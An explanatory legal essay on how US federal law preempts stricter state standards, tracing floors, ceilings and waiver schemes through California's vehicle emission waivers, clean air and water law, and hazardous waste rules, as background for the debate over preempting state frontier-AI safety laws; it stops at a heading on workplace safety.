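# Federal floors, stricter state standards and federal waiver powers, from environmental law to frontier AI

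## How federal and state law share authority

In the United States, the federal government and the states often regulate the same business. A factory may face both a federal and a state limit on what it releases into a river. When the two differ, which one controls depends mostly on the federal statute. Many federal environmental statutes set a minimum standard and let states set stricter ones. Some statutes void stricter state standards unless a federal agency lifts the ban, and others make them binding unless an agency sets them aside.

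Several states have passed safety laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and Congress is debating whether to displace those laws. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found the case for federal rules strongest in model development, largely because developers sell the same model nationwide.

### Three ways federal law displaces state law

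The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", and judges in every state must follow it even against their own state's law. Federal law can therefore displace state law, which is called preemption. The states have a general power to govern, known as the police power, which they use to protect public health, safety and welfare. The federal government has no such general power, so Congress can act only under powers that the Constitution gives it, such as the power over interstate commerce. Where Congress acts validly, its law prevails. In *Federal Preemption*, a primer for members of Congress, Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) divide the Supreme Court's cases into express preemption and two kinds of implied preemption, field and conflict.

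Express preemption rests on a clause in the federal statute. Federal pesticide law, for example, forbids states to impose labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. John Durnell, who blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his lymphoma, won $1.25 million from a Missouri jury because the label carried no cancer warning. In June 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that result by 7 to 2 in *Monsanto v. Durnell*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved the label without a warning and Monsanto could not change it alone, so the majority treated the jury's demand for one as an extra state requirement (Hjelmaas, 2026, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). Justice Jackson, dissenting with Justice Gorsuch, thought Missouri had asked only for the adequate warning that the federal statute already required. Missouri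 could still ban the product, because states may forbid a pesticide even though they may not rewrite its label (Targ, Leopold and colleagues, 2026, *Supreme Court*).

Clauses with this wording make it hard for states to set stricter rules. In 2012 the Court held California's slaughterhouse rules void under one such clause, although Adkins and colleagues point out that slaughterhouses could have obeyed both the federal and state rules.

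Field preemption needs no such clause. It applies when Congress has taken over a whole subject, and it displaces every state rule on that subject, even one identical to the federal rule. The classic case involves grain warehouses, which both levels of government regulated until 1931, when Congress made federal authority exclusive over warehouses with a federal license. In *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court held that states could no longer regulate those warehouses' rates or their mixing of good grain with inferior grain, even where the federal rules were more modest than the state's. Courts are reluctant to find field preemption, and a long, detailed federal statute is not enough on its own to establish it.

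Conflict preemption applies when a state law conflicts with federal law in practice. The Supreme Court has illustrated this with two hypothetical avocado laws. If federal law forbids the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil, and a state forbids the sale of avocados with less than 8%, no grower can sell an avocado in that state without breaking one of the laws, so federal law overrides the state law.

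Pollution limits rarely conflict in that way, because a factory that meets the stricter limit also meets the looser one. A stricter state standard is more vulnerable to another branch of the doctrine, obstacle preemption, under which state law yields if it frustrates Congress's purpose. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), plaintiffs argued that Honda had been negligent in designing a car without a driver's airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several restraints, to hold down costs and let the public get used to airbags, and the Court held that the state claims would defeat that plan. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have since called on the Court to abandon obstacle preemption because it relies on purposes that may not appear in the statute. As of 2023, theirs was a minority view, according to Adkins and colleagues.

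### Limits on preemption

*Rice* is also the usual source for the presumption against preemption, which favors the states. Courts assume that a federal statute leaves the states' historic police powers alone unless displacing them was "the clear and manifest purpose of Congress". The U.S. Supreme Court applied the presumption in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), even though the federal government had regulated drug labels for more than a century. Diana Levine lost an arm after an injection of Wyeth's drug Phenergan, and a Vermont jury found the drug's warning inadequate, although the federal Food and Drug Administration had deemed it sufficient. The Court let the verdict stand, noting that Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without prior approval. Monsanto could not have done so, and its case depended on an express preemption clause.

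It is unclear how much weight the presumption against preemption carries today. In 2016 the Court suggested that it does not apply where a statute has an express preemption clause. Several federal appeals courts have followed that suggestion, while one still applies the presumption in areas that states have historically regulated. In many other cases the justices have not mentioned it. If Congress wants stricter state laws to survive, it would do better to say so in the statute than to rely on the presumption.

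The U.S. Supreme Court set a firmer limit on preemption in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). A soldier wounded by a suicide bomber at an American base in Afghanistan brought state-law claims against the military contractor responsible for supervising the bomber. The Court held 6 to 3 that federal law did not displace the claims, because the military had neither ordered nor authorized what the contractor did. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that preemption must rest on the Constitution or on a valid federal statute. Alexander (2026), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug companies, observed that the majority opinion does not discuss the presumption against preemption.

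By the same reasoning, a federal policy in favor of light regulation does not displace state law unless a statute supports it. Agency decisions can do so, as the EPA's label approval did in *Durnell*, if Congress has given the agency that authority. Justice Thomas joined that decision but questioned whether agency action can ever displace state law. His doubt would matter a good deal for any arrangement that depends on an agency.

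Congress also cannot give orders to state legislatures. A 1992 federal statute barred states from authorizing sports betting, which New Jersey wanted to do. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court struck the statute down and gave two conditions for a valid preempting law. Congress must be using a power the Constitution grants it (the Supremacy Clause grants none), and the law must regulate private actors rather than states. The ban on state authorization failed the second condition because it only gave orders to state legislatures, without giving anyone a federal right to run a betting business or forbidding anyone to run one.

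The Court had applied this rule before. *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering*, from the Congressional Research Service, describes two federal laws the Court had already struck down. One made states either take ownership of radioactive waste or pass certain laws, and the other made state officers run background checks on handgun buyers. Congress may still offer states a choice, as it does in the federal surface-mining statute, which the Court upheld. Under that statute, a state can run the regulatory program itself or leave the work to the federal government.

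The wording of a preemption clause does not settle whether it passes the *Murphy* test. The federal airline statute of 1978 provides that no state shall enact a law relating to airlines' rates, routes or services. This reads like an order to the states, but the Court interprets it as giving airlines a federal right to set their fares and routes subject only to federal constraints.

That reading leaves open whether Congress must replace the state laws it removes with a federal rule. Fu and Phillips-Robins read *Murphy* to require an accompanying federal scheme that regulates private conduct. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, suggests otherwise. It gives the example of a federal law that frees private parties from a state tax. Such a law confers a right on them and so fits the Court's own description of preemption. The airline statute gives this second reading some support, since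 Congress passed it largely to remove federal regulation. But airlines remained subject to some federal constraints, and *Murphy* did not decide what happens when Congress leaves none. The question became practical in 2025, with a proposal to bar state AI laws for ten years without a federal replacement.

### Floors, ceilings and savings clauses

Suppose federal law limits a pollutant to 10 units and one state sets its own limit at 5. A factory in that state releases 8.

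If the federal limit is a floor, states may set stricter limits but not looser ones. For example, if the federal limit is 10 units and the state limit is 5, both apply, and a factory that releases 8 units must cut its releases to 5. To release more than 5, the factory has to persuade the state to loosen its limit, which the state may do only up to 10. Releasing more than 10 would require a change in federal law.

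If the federal limit is a ceiling, states may not set a stricter one. The state's limit of 5 is void, and the factory can keep releasing 8. There is no waiver for the state to apply for. Only Congress, or a federal agency with power over the standard, can set a limit below 10, and that limit would normally apply to factories in every state.

Congress often protects stricter state standards with a savings clause, a provision that identifies the state laws that survive the federal statute. The clause in the federal hazardous-waste statute preserves states' power to impose requirements "more stringent" than the federal regulations. Some savings clauses protect less than they seem to. The vehicle-safety statute in *Geier* preserved carmakers' liability under state common law, the law that judges develop case by case. The Court accepted that this clause kept the airbag claims outside the statute's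 express ban, but still held them void as an obstacle to the federal plan. For the invented pollutant, a clause that preserves lawsuits against the factory would give weaker protection than one that names stricter state limits.

Buzbee (2007) argued in *Asymmetrical Regulation* that the choice between a federal floor and a federal ceiling determines how many institutions get to decide. Agencies act slowly, work from old information and sometimes fall under the influence of the industries they regulate. With a floor, a state can respond when the federal standard is too lax. A ceiling, which Buzbee prefers to call a "unitary federal choice", leaves everyone with a single decision until the federal government revisits it. The case for ceilings is that manufacturers can plan around one rule and sell one product nationwide. Both arguments are about how institutions are likely to behave, and neither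 shows how often states set stricter standards when a floor allows it. Ceilings have been far less common than floors, as Buzbee (2009) noted.

Both terms also presuppose a federal standard, as does the whole literature on the subject, according to *Null Preemption* (2010). A law that removed the state's limit of 5 when there was no federal limit of 10 would be neither a floor nor a ceiling, and would leave the factory with no limit at all.

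### Three arrangements that the word "waiver" blurs

Congress can choose an arrangement between a plain floor and a plain ceiling by giving a federal agency some power over stricter state standards. People tend to call any such arrangement a waiver system, although a waiver can either bring a state standard into force or take it out of force. The table uses the same example of a factory releasing 8 units.

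| Arrangement | What the factory must do at first | Who must act to change that | What the factory must do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver of preemption | Stay under 10; the state's 5 is void | The state applies, and the federal agency grants the waiver | Cut to 5 |
| Waiver of a state standard | Cut to 5 | The federal agency waives the state's limit | Stay under 10 |
| Agency review | Cut to 5 | The federal agency finds that the state's limit fails a statutory test | Stay under 10 |

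California can set its own standards for new cars only if a federal agency waives the federal preemption of state standards. Under Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up contaminated sites, an agency can waive a state standard itself. A waiver therefore increases the state's authority in the first case and reduces it in the second.

An agency may also do nothing, because it is short of staff, is waiting for an election or would rather not decide. Under a waiver of preemption, the factory's limit then stays at 10 units until the agency answers the state's application. Under a waiver of a state standard or agency review, the limit stays at 5 units, and it is the factory that presses for a decision. Even if Congress writes identical criteria into all three arrangements, it can get different results by choosing which limit applies until the agency decides.

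When the agency waives a state standard, it excuses someone, perhaps at a single site, from an otherwise valid rule that can still bind everyone else. Agency review looks like a waiver in the table, but there the agency judges the rule itself. If the state's standard of 5 fails the test, it doesn't apply to any factory that the finding covers.

When a federal agency reviews state laws, the risk to a stricter state law depends on the test Congress wrote. Federal law on home sale closings, for instance, displaces only state laws that are inconsistent with it, and lets the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau decide which ones are. But the bureau may not find a state law inconsistent if it gives consumers greater protection, so a stricter state law is about as safe as it would be above a federal floor. It would be much less secure if Congress had told the bureau to decide whether the state law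 burdens interstate commerce.

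## 1959–1990: California's car standards and the first waiver of preemption

California can ask for a waiver of preemption because it regulated car emissions before the federal government did. Industry grew very fast around Los Angeles during the Second World War, and most people drove to work because the area had little public transport. A brownish haze settled over Los Angeles County and irritated people's eyes and lungs. Kennedy and Weekes wrote *Control of Automobile Emissions* as lawyers for the county. It had fought pollution from factories and other fixed sources for about twenty years, but the smog remained, and by the late 1960s most people there blamed cars.

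In 1959 the California legislature told the state's public health director to determine, by February 1960, how much exhaust pollution was compatible with public health, including "prevention of irritation to the senses". The resulting standards affected drivers only indirectly, by guiding a new state board that tested and certified devices for cutting emissions. A device became compulsory only once the board had certified two. The state's attorney general explained the two-device rule as a way to encourage research, since companies had some 44 devices in development. Critics replied that if the state had held back the Salk polio vaccine until a rival appeared, many more children would have had polio. The legislature eventually let a single device suffice if it cost no more than $65, needed no more than $15 of upkeep a year, lasted 50,000 miles and was licensed by its owner for other companies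 to make.

These efforts gave California the country's first vehicle emission standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025). The standards covered exhaust as well as fumes from the crankcase, the housing around the engine's crankshaft.

### The fear of fifty-one sets of rules

Carmakers opposed California's limits and, after losing, argued that California was a special case that neither the federal government nor other states needed to follow. Fu and Phillips-Robins date the industry's change of mind to when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own rules. Carmakers then called for national standards because they could tolerate separate rules in one state but not in a growing number of states.

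In 1965 Congress authorized the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare to set national emission standards, without saying whether states could still set their own. States generally assumed that they could, and several passed their own programs. *Motor and Equipment Manufacturers Association, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (*MEMA*), a 1979 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), recounts that carmakers then warned Congress of "fifty-one separate sets" of requirements. There would be one set for each state and one for the federal government. That patchwork never developed. Congress had preempted the states by the time the first federal standards, largely borrowed from California, applied to 1968 models.

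The 1967 bill had no preemption clause when senators introduced it. California wanted to keep its right to set stricter standards, while the industry insisted that its manufacturing methods required a single national standard. The Senate committee compromised by preempting every state's standards for new cars and letting California apply for an exception. Senator George Murphy of California had persuaded the committee that the state's "unique problems and pioneering efforts" justified the exception.

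### "May" or "shall"

The Senate's text provided that the Secretary "shall" waive preemption for California unless he made a specified finding against the state. Manufacturers complained to the House committee about the burden of two sets of rules, and the committee changed the text so that the Secretary "may" waive preemption "upon a showing by California" that its standards were more stringent than the federal ones.

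Under the new wording, the Secretary could have turned down even a well-supported request, and California would have lost if the evidence was inconclusive. Two of the state's representatives, John Moss and Lionel Van Deerlin, protested in a separate statement. Moss then offered an amendment on the House floor to restore the Senate's language word for word. Representative Harvey, who opposed the amendment, played down the difference between the two versions, but several members explained that only the committee's version put the burden of proof on California. The House adopted the amendment.

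The final votes don't reflect any of this. The Senate passed the bill 88 to 0 in July 1967, according to the Congressional Record, and the House passed it 362 to 0 in November, according to the roll-call database Voteview.

Murphy had won the exception in the Senate, and Moss later rescued it. When the bill came back to the Senate for final approval, Murphy made the only comment on the waiver. He said California would act as a "testing agent" for emission controls and the whole country would benefit from its research.

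### Section 209(b), step by step

The preemption and the waiver first appeared as section 208 of the Air Quality Act of 1967 and are now section 209 of the Clean Air Act. Subsection (a) forbids states to adopt or enforce any standard relating to emissions from new motor vehicles. It does not cover used cars, and the section expressly leaves states free to regulate the use of vehicles already registered. Subsection (b) contains the waiver, and the power to grant it passed from the Secretary to the Administrator of the EPA.

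To qualify for a waiver, a state must have adopted emission standards for new vehicles, other than crankcase standards, before March 30, 1966. The 1967 act set this date, and Congress kept it when it amended the text in 1977. The statute does not name California, but no other state had adopted such standards in time, so only California can qualify.

California must then find that its standards, taken together ("in the aggregate"), protect public health and welfare at least as well as the federal ones. Congress gave this judgment to the state. The EPA announces the request, offers a public hearing and takes comments. It must then grant the waiver unless the Administrator makes one of three findings.

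One ground for refusing a waiver is that California's determination was arbitrary and capricious. The EPA Administrator may not refuse merely because he would have weighed the risks differently. GAO's *Clean Air Act* (2009), a review by Congress's audit office, found that the EPA had relied on this ground only once, and only for part of a request. That case concerned a rule on fuel vapor that escapes during refueling.

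The Administrator must also refuse a waiver if California "does not need such State standards to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions". Congress had Los Angeles smog in mind. The EPA first denied a request on this ground in 2008, when California sought a waiver for greenhouse gas standards.

The last ground is inconsistency with section 202(a), which governs the federal standards. In practice, this depends on whether carmakers can develop the necessary technology at a reasonable cost before the rule takes effect. California's test procedures would also be inconsistent if a carmaker could not use the same test vehicle to pass both the state and federal tests.

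Most of California's partial defeats have been on this last ground. In 1973 the EPA refused a nitrogen oxide limit for 1975 light trucks because no available technology could meet it, and suggested a looser one. In 1975 it found that manufacturers could apply new controls on fuel evaporation to their 1978 models but not their 1977 models, so it granted the waiver from 1978 on. These decisions delayed or softened California's standards for a year or so but left the state's program in place.

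### Who has to prove what

*MEMA* arose from a California rule that limited the maintenance carmakers could require of owners. The state had found that cars on the road polluted more than prototypes of the same models did in certification tests, and its staff blamed this partly on poor upkeep. Under the rule, a manufacturer could require new spark plugs no more than once every 30,000 miles, for example, which gave it a reason to build longer-lasting parts. The EPA granted a waiver in July 1978, and General Motors, Chrysler and several trade associations sued.

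The challengers argued that California had to prove that it met the statutory tests. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, relying on the word "shall" and on the House's vote for the Moss amendment. In the court's view, Congress had rejected this argument twelve years earlier. Under the ruling, the EPA must presume that California's rules and findings satisfy the statute, and opponents must persuade the Administrator otherwise.

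Opponents needed "clear and compelling evidence" to show that the maintenance rule undermined the protection California's standards gave, but they could show that carmakers were unable to comply in time by proving it was more likely than not. The court set these levels for enforcement procedures and left open how much proof other waiver disputes would require. It also held that the EPA did not have to ask whether California needed the maintenance rule to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions, because air quality could justify an emission limit but never a particular interval between spark plug changes.

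The burden of proof decided the case. General Motors had written to the EPA of its "belief" that the rule might weaken California's standards, but supplied no data. Carmakers did produce some test results showing that drive belts loosened after a car's first use. But most of the loosening happened within the first twenty miles, and the EPA concluded that dealers could check the belts before a sale.

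The court also ruled that the EPA did not have to consider whether California's rule violated the Constitution or harmed competition in the car-parts trade, and that the statute's reference to the cost of compliance did not call for a general weighing of costs against benefits. The EPA had accepted much the same limit in 1971, when it reversed an earlier refusal and agreed that it could not deny a waiver on the ground that a rule's costs exceeded its benefits, as long as manufacturers had enough time to comply.

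Opponents could still defeat a waiver in court, at least in part. In the same year as *MEMA*, the D.C. Circuit reversed the part of a waiver that let California apply its nitrogen oxide limit of 1.0 gram per mile to small carmakers in the 1980 and 1981 model years (Environmental Law Reporter's *American Motors Corp. v. Blum* (1979)). The EPA also has to weigh opponents' evidence and explain its decision, or a court may set the waiver aside.

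The burden of proof does not protect California from delay, however, because its standard stays void until the EPA acts. The EPA decided the 1975 request on fuel evaporation in under three months, but it took five years to decide on the refueling rule, from July 1997 to August 2002.

### Comparing standards in the aggregate

The 1967 act required each California standard to be "more stringent" than the corresponding federal one. By the mid-1970s this was a problem for California, which considered nitrogen oxides, an ingredient of smog, a more serious threat than carbon monoxide. The state wanted a much tighter limit on nitrogen oxides, but engineers might not be able to build a control system that met both that limit and the strict federal limit on carbon monoxide.

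As a hypothetical example, suppose the federal limits are 3 grams per mile of carbon monoxide and 2 of nitrogen oxides, and California wants limits of 6 and 1. California's carbon monoxide limit would fail the 1967 test because it is looser than the federal one. To keep its nitrogen oxide limit, the state would have to tighten its carbon monoxide limit too, and then perhaps no carmaker could meet both.

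In 1977 Congress told California to compare its standards with the federal standards as a whole. The state could now find that removing an extra gram of nitrogen oxides would help its residents' health more than allowing 3 more grams of carbon monoxide would harm it. The statute does not specify how much of one pollutant offsets another. According to the House committee's report, the Administrator asks only whether the state acted unreasonably in weighing the pollutants' risks in light of its own air quality, landscape, atmospheric chemistry and climate. If every California standard is at least as strict as its federal counterpart, the law treats the set as protective enough without any weighing.

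The trade also depends on a provision that a car meeting California's standards under a waiver counts as meeting the federal standards. Otherwise the federal carbon monoxide limit of 3 would still have applied in California, and the looser state limit would have been useless to carmakers. A waiver therefore lets California be less strict than the federal government on one pollutant in order to be stricter on another, which an ordinary federal floor would not allow.

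### Why there are two standards and not fifty

In 1977, Congress added section 177 to the Clean Air Act, letting other states adopt standards "identical to the California standards for which a waiver has been granted". A state that does so needs no waiver of its own, but both it and California must give manufacturers two years' notice. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gives the 1977 date in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), while the Congressional Research Service gives 1990, perhaps because Congress amended section 177 that year.

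New York, for example, can keep the federal standard or copy California's, but it cannot adopt one in between or one stricter than California's. It can copy California's standard only if the EPA has granted California a waiver.

A state could have copied California's emission limits exactly and then enforced them in a way that forced carmakers to build a special version for that state. The 1990 amendment prohibited this. States that copy California may not restrict the sale of cars certified there or take any action that has the effect of creating a car different from California's, which the statute calls a "third vehicle".

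Carmakers therefore have at most two sets of emission standards to meet, and can build what a law-firm note on Mondaq (2026) calls "federal cars" and "California cars". When another state adopts California's standards, carmakers have to ship more California cars there, but they do not have to design a third version. They still bear the cost of producing and distributing two versions, or of building every car to meet both sets of standards. Dealers and buyers bear some of the cost too. A federal court in New York observed in 1993 that dealers in a state that copied California's standards could sell only California-certified cars.

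By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's vehicle standards. California estimated that it and those states accounted for about 40% of new light-duty vehicle registrations in 2023 and about a quarter of heavy-duty ones. States can adopt some of the standards and not others, so the group varies by rule. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) counted 17 states that followed California on light-duty vehicles but only 10 on heavy-duty ones.

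### How many waivers California has received

Published counts of California's waivers range from "more than 50" to "more than 100". GAO found about 42 waivers granted in full and nine in part in records up to 2008, but too many documents were missing for an exact total. The Congressional Research Service (2008) counted at least 53. The California Air Resources Board, which writes the state's standards, claims more than 100 over fifty years in its *California Waiver General Background* (2019). The Congressional Research Service now also gives more than 100, for "new and amended" standards, while the 2026 note on Mondaq still gives "more than 50".

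Some of the difference comes from waivers granted after 2008. The rest probably depends on what people count. Holland & Knight's figure of more than 100 covers "waivers and authorizations". Authorizations are federal approvals for off-road engines, such as those in harbor craft, and the EPA's *Vehicle Emissions California Waivers and Authorizations* treats them as a different process. When California amends a rule that already has a waiver, the EPA may also just confirm that the change falls within the scope of the old waiver. In a single notice, the EPA granted one new waiver for heavy-duty vehicles and confirmed two sets of amendments, which could count as one waiver or three.

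California had received about 50 full or partial waivers by 2008. The figure of more than 100 probably covers federal approvals more broadly. The EPA has issued only one outright refusal, the greenhouse-gas denial of 2008.

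## 1970–1992: Federal floors in air, water, waste and workplace law

California needs the EPA's permission to enforce its own standards for new cars, but it can tighten the limits on a refinery or a power plant without it. Section 116 of the Clean Air Act lets every state adopt "any standard or limitation respecting emissions of air pollutants", as long as it is at least as strict as the federal limits in force. The exceptions mostly concern moving sources such as cars and aircraft (OpenJurist, *42 USC 7416*). Congress wrote similar floors into its water and hazardous-waste laws during the 1970s. It gave the states much less freedom in workplace safety, and almost none in nuclear safety.

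### Air: how a state limit becomes federal law

Under the 1970 Clean Air Act, the EPA decides how much of a pollutant the outdoor air may contain. Each state then writes an implementation plan that specifies how much factories and power plants must cut their emissions to meet the national standard. Section 110 listed eight criteria for these plans and required the EPA to approve any plan that met them.

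In 1971 the EPA set standards for six pollutants, including sulfur dioxide. Only one of Missouri's five air regions, around St. Louis, exceeded the health-based limit for sulfur dioxide, so the state wrote a strict plan that concentrated on that area. The EPA approved the plan in May 1972. Union Electric, which ran three coal-fired plants there, did not challenge the plan in court within the 30 days allowed. Instead, it obtained one-year variances from state and local agencies. Two of the variances had expired by May 1974, when the EPA notified the company that its plants were violating the plan. Union Electric then went to court, claiming that economic and technical difficulties made compliance impossible.

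Utilities argued that the EPA had to reject state plans that were too strict as well as those that were too lax. One of the eight criteria called for controls "as may be necessary" to meet the national standards, and the utilities read this as ruling out anything stricter. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976). The Court reasoned that the House and Senate bills had both expressly allowed stricter plans, and that the committee that merged the bills had no power to drop a provision on which both chambers agreed. It added that the utilities' reading would have forced a strict state to run two sets of limits, one in its federally approved plan and one outside it. A state could therefore demand technology that did not yet exist and accept that it might "lose a certain industry if attainment is not possible".

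Section 116 of the Clean Air Act already allowed Missouri to enforce a stricter limit without the EPA's approval. Approval let the EPA enforce the limit too, even if the state would rather not act. Union Electric's lawyer told the justices that the state's rule "by EPA approval has become Federal law", according to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript. The Act also lets private citizens sue violators.

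EPA approval also makes a state's limit harder to relax. A state can grant a company a variance, but the federally enforceable plan changes only when the EPA accepts the variance as a revision. In *Train v. NRDC* (1975), which Justia summarizes, the Court let the EPA accept variances as revisions as long as the state would still meet the national standards on time. Massachusetts requested a revision in 1985 to give a General Motors paint shop more time. The EPA took almost three years to refuse, and in the meantime sued the company for missing the original deadline. The Supreme Court held in *General Motors v. United States* (1990) that the delay did not prevent the EPA from enforcing the existing plan. Federal delay therefore kept a stricter state limit in force after the state wanted to loosen it, whereas under section 209 it keeps California's stricter car standards from taking effect.

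A company that cannot comply may still make its case to the state agency, ask for a variance or go to the state courts. Justice Powell agreed with the *Union Electric* decision as a reading of the statute but worried that shutting off a city's electricity could harm public health more than the polluted air would.

### Water: one permit for federal and state limits

The Clean Water Act of 1972 combines federal and state limits in a permit. Anyone who discharges pollutants from a pipe or another "point source" into federally protected waters needs one, either from the EPA or from a state with an approved permit program. Some limits are based on what pollution controls can achieve in that industry nationwide, and others on the state's standards for the water receiving the discharge. Under section 303, each state decides what a body of water is for, such as swimming or trout fishing, and sets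 criteria that the water must meet. The EPA reviews these standards and can replace any that fall short of the act's requirements. Section 510 protects stricter state standards in much the same words as section 116 of the Clean Air Act.

Section 301(b)(1)(C) makes the state's standards part of federal law by requiring "any more stringent limitation" necessary to meet them. Suppose a paper mill can cut its discharge of a pollutant to 10 units with ordinary technology, but trout will survive in the river only if the mill releases no more than 5. The permit must then limit the mill to 5, even if the EPA writes it, and the EPA can penalize the mill for releasing 8.

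A state's standard can affect a polluter in another state. In 1985 the EPA gave Fayetteville, Arkansas, a permit to discharge treated sewage into a stream that flows through several creeks and into the Illinois River 22 miles upstream of the Oklahoma border. Oklahoma objected that its standards allowed no degradation of the river on its side. EPA regulations required the permit to ensure compliance with the standards of every affected state, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld that requirement in *Arkansas v. Oklahoma* (1992).

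Oklahoma still lost. A lower court had read the act to forbid any discharge that would add to an existing violation downstream, but the Supreme Court found no such ban. It accepted the EPA's test of whether the sewage would cause a detectable violation of Oklahoma's standards, and the agency had found that it would not.

Oklahoma could object only through the federal permit process. In *International Paper v. Ouellette* (1987), the Court had held that Vermont landowners could sue a paper mill across Lake Champlain in New York under New York law, but not under Vermont's nuisance law. So the act allows a downstream state to protect its water against upstream polluters, but whoever issues the permit makes the decision about each polluter. If a state issues it, the EPA can object.

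In *San Francisco v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited how permits can put state water quality standards into effect. San Francisco's permit for a sewage plant on the Pacific forbade the city to contribute to a violation of any applicable standard, without specifying what the city had to do to avoid one. The Court held 5 to 4 that section 301(b)(1)(C) does not authorize conditions that make a discharger responsible for the quality of the water it discharges into. The permit writer has to determine what the discharger must do and put that in the permit. Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters on this point, thought that an order not to violate the standards was an ordinary "limitation".

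States can set standards as strict as before, but a standard is now much harder to enforce against a particular plant unless someone has translated it into a numerical limit or required practice for that plant. This takes data and staff, so a state with an ambitious standard and a short-staffed permit office may get less from the standard than the statute suggests.

### Section 401: state conditions on federal licenses

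Hydroelectric dams, interstate gas pipelines and many projects that fill wetlands need a license or permit from a federal agency. If the project may cause a discharge, section 401 of the Clean Water Act requires the applicant to first ask the state to certify that the project will comply with water quality requirements. The state can agree, agree with conditions, refuse or waive its right to decide. If the state refuses, the federal agency cannot issue the license or permit. Any conditions the state attaches become requirements of the federal license or permit (Christensen 2026, *The Pendulum Swings Back*). A state that misses its deadline, which cannot exceed a year, automatically waives its right to decide.

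Washington State used this power on a proposed dam that would have diverted water from the Dosewallips River. It required the operator to leave a minimum flow in the river to protect salmon and steelhead. The operator argued that section 401 covered only discharges and that a minimum flow was not a limit on a discharge. In *PUD No. 1 of Jefferson County v. Washington Department of Ecology* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 for the state. The Court held that once a project involves some discharge, the state may attach conditions to "the activity as a whole".

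States later used section 401 to block coal terminals, gas export facilities and pipelines, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Section 401 Water Quality Certification* (2026). New York refused a pipeline in 2017 because it thought the project did too little to protect hundreds of streams and wetlands, according to The Independent's *EPA proposes limiting power of states and tribes to block major projects* (2026). States also extended the one-year deadline by having applicants withdraw and resubmit their requests. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2019 that California and Oregon had gone too far with this practice for a group of dams on the Klamath River. Federal energy regulators then relied on that ruling to find that New York had waived its authority over another pipeline.

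The EPA narrowed the states' reviews in 2020 and widened them again in 2023. On December 2, 2026, it announced a final rule that narrows them once more. A state may consider only whether the discharge itself meets water quality requirements, and it may not ask an applicant to withdraw and resubmit. The rule also ends state review of federal permits that have no individual applicant, such as the nationwide permits that the Army Corps of Engineers issues for whole categories of projects. Nationwide and other general permits account for more than 90% of the Corps's permitting, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *States May Lose CWA Section 401 Powers* (2026). The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication, according to Headwaters Wire's *EPA finalizes rule limiting state Clean Water Act 401 reviews* (2026).

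When the EPA proposed the rule in January, it argued that the dissent in *PUD No. 1* had been right. It saw no need to follow the majority, which in its view had merely deferred to the agency under a doctrine the Court abandoned in 2024. The Environmental Law Institute replied that the majority had decided the question from the statute's text and mentioned deference only afterwards. The opinion supports the Institute's reading, and without help from Congress the rule would have been vulnerable in court.

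Congress did help. On December 3, 2026, the day after the EPA's announcement, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which rewrites section 401. Hunton's *Top Ten Things to Know About BAAJA*, a law firm's guide to the act, sets out the new terms:

- A state may refuse certification only on clear and convincing evidence that no reasonable condition or change to the project would let it comply with water quality requirements, or that the application is still incomplete after the applicant has had a chance to fix it.
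- Each condition must be necessary for compliance and the least burdensome way to achieve it, and the state again needs clear and convincing evidence.
- The state has a year to decide, or nine months for interstate power lines and some gas projects. If it misses the deadline it loses its say, and no court can review that result.

When California seeks a car waiver, its opponents have to produce the evidence, but under the new section 401, a state that wants to stop or change a federally licensed project has to produce the evidence itself and meet a high standard of proof.

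What remains of *PUD No. 1* is less clear. Washington's minimum flow rested on a water quality standard that protected the river as fish habitat, so a similar condition on a dam might still qualify under the new statute, regardless of the EPA's rule. But 93 opposing organizations warned Congress in a November letter, published by Waterkeeper Alliance (2026), that states could no longer consider a project's effects on fish passage or the refilling of aquifers.

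Breakthrough Journal's *The Unmistakable Need for BAAJA’s Clean Water Act 401 Reform* defended the change on environmental grounds, arguing that without it a hostile state could use section 401 to block power lines that would carry wind energy to other states. The argument has some force, because section 401 has always been more than a floor. Besides raising the cost of a dam or pipeline through a strict water quality standard, a state can refuse certification and end a project that mostly benefits people elsewhere.

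### Hazardous waste

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) of 1976 governs hazardous waste from production to disposal. Under section 3009, states may not set weaker requirements than the federal regulations, but they may set stricter ones, including for where disposal sites may go. A state can also apply to run the program. Once the EPA authorizes it, the state's rules replace the federal ones, and the EPA can enforce the state's rules.

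The EPA distinguishes between state rules that are stricter than federal rules and state rules that cover more. If federal rules require a company to inspect its waste tanks every month and an authorized state requires it every week, the EPA can enforce the weekly inspections. If the state instead adds a substance to its list of hazardous wastes, the addition is valid, but it falls outside the federal program and only the state can enforce it.

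Not every harsh state measure counts as "more stringent". Under EPA regulations, a state program is inconsistent with the federal one if it unreasonably restricts waste shipments from other states. It may also be found inconsistent if it bans treatment or disposal with no basis in health or environmental protection. In *ENSCO v. Dumas* (1986), a federal appeals court struck down an Arkansas county's ban on storing, treating or disposing of the most acutely hazardous wastes. Congress had wanted such waste treated safely, and there would be nowhere to treat it if every county could refuse it.

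### Workplace safety: strict rules need an approved plan

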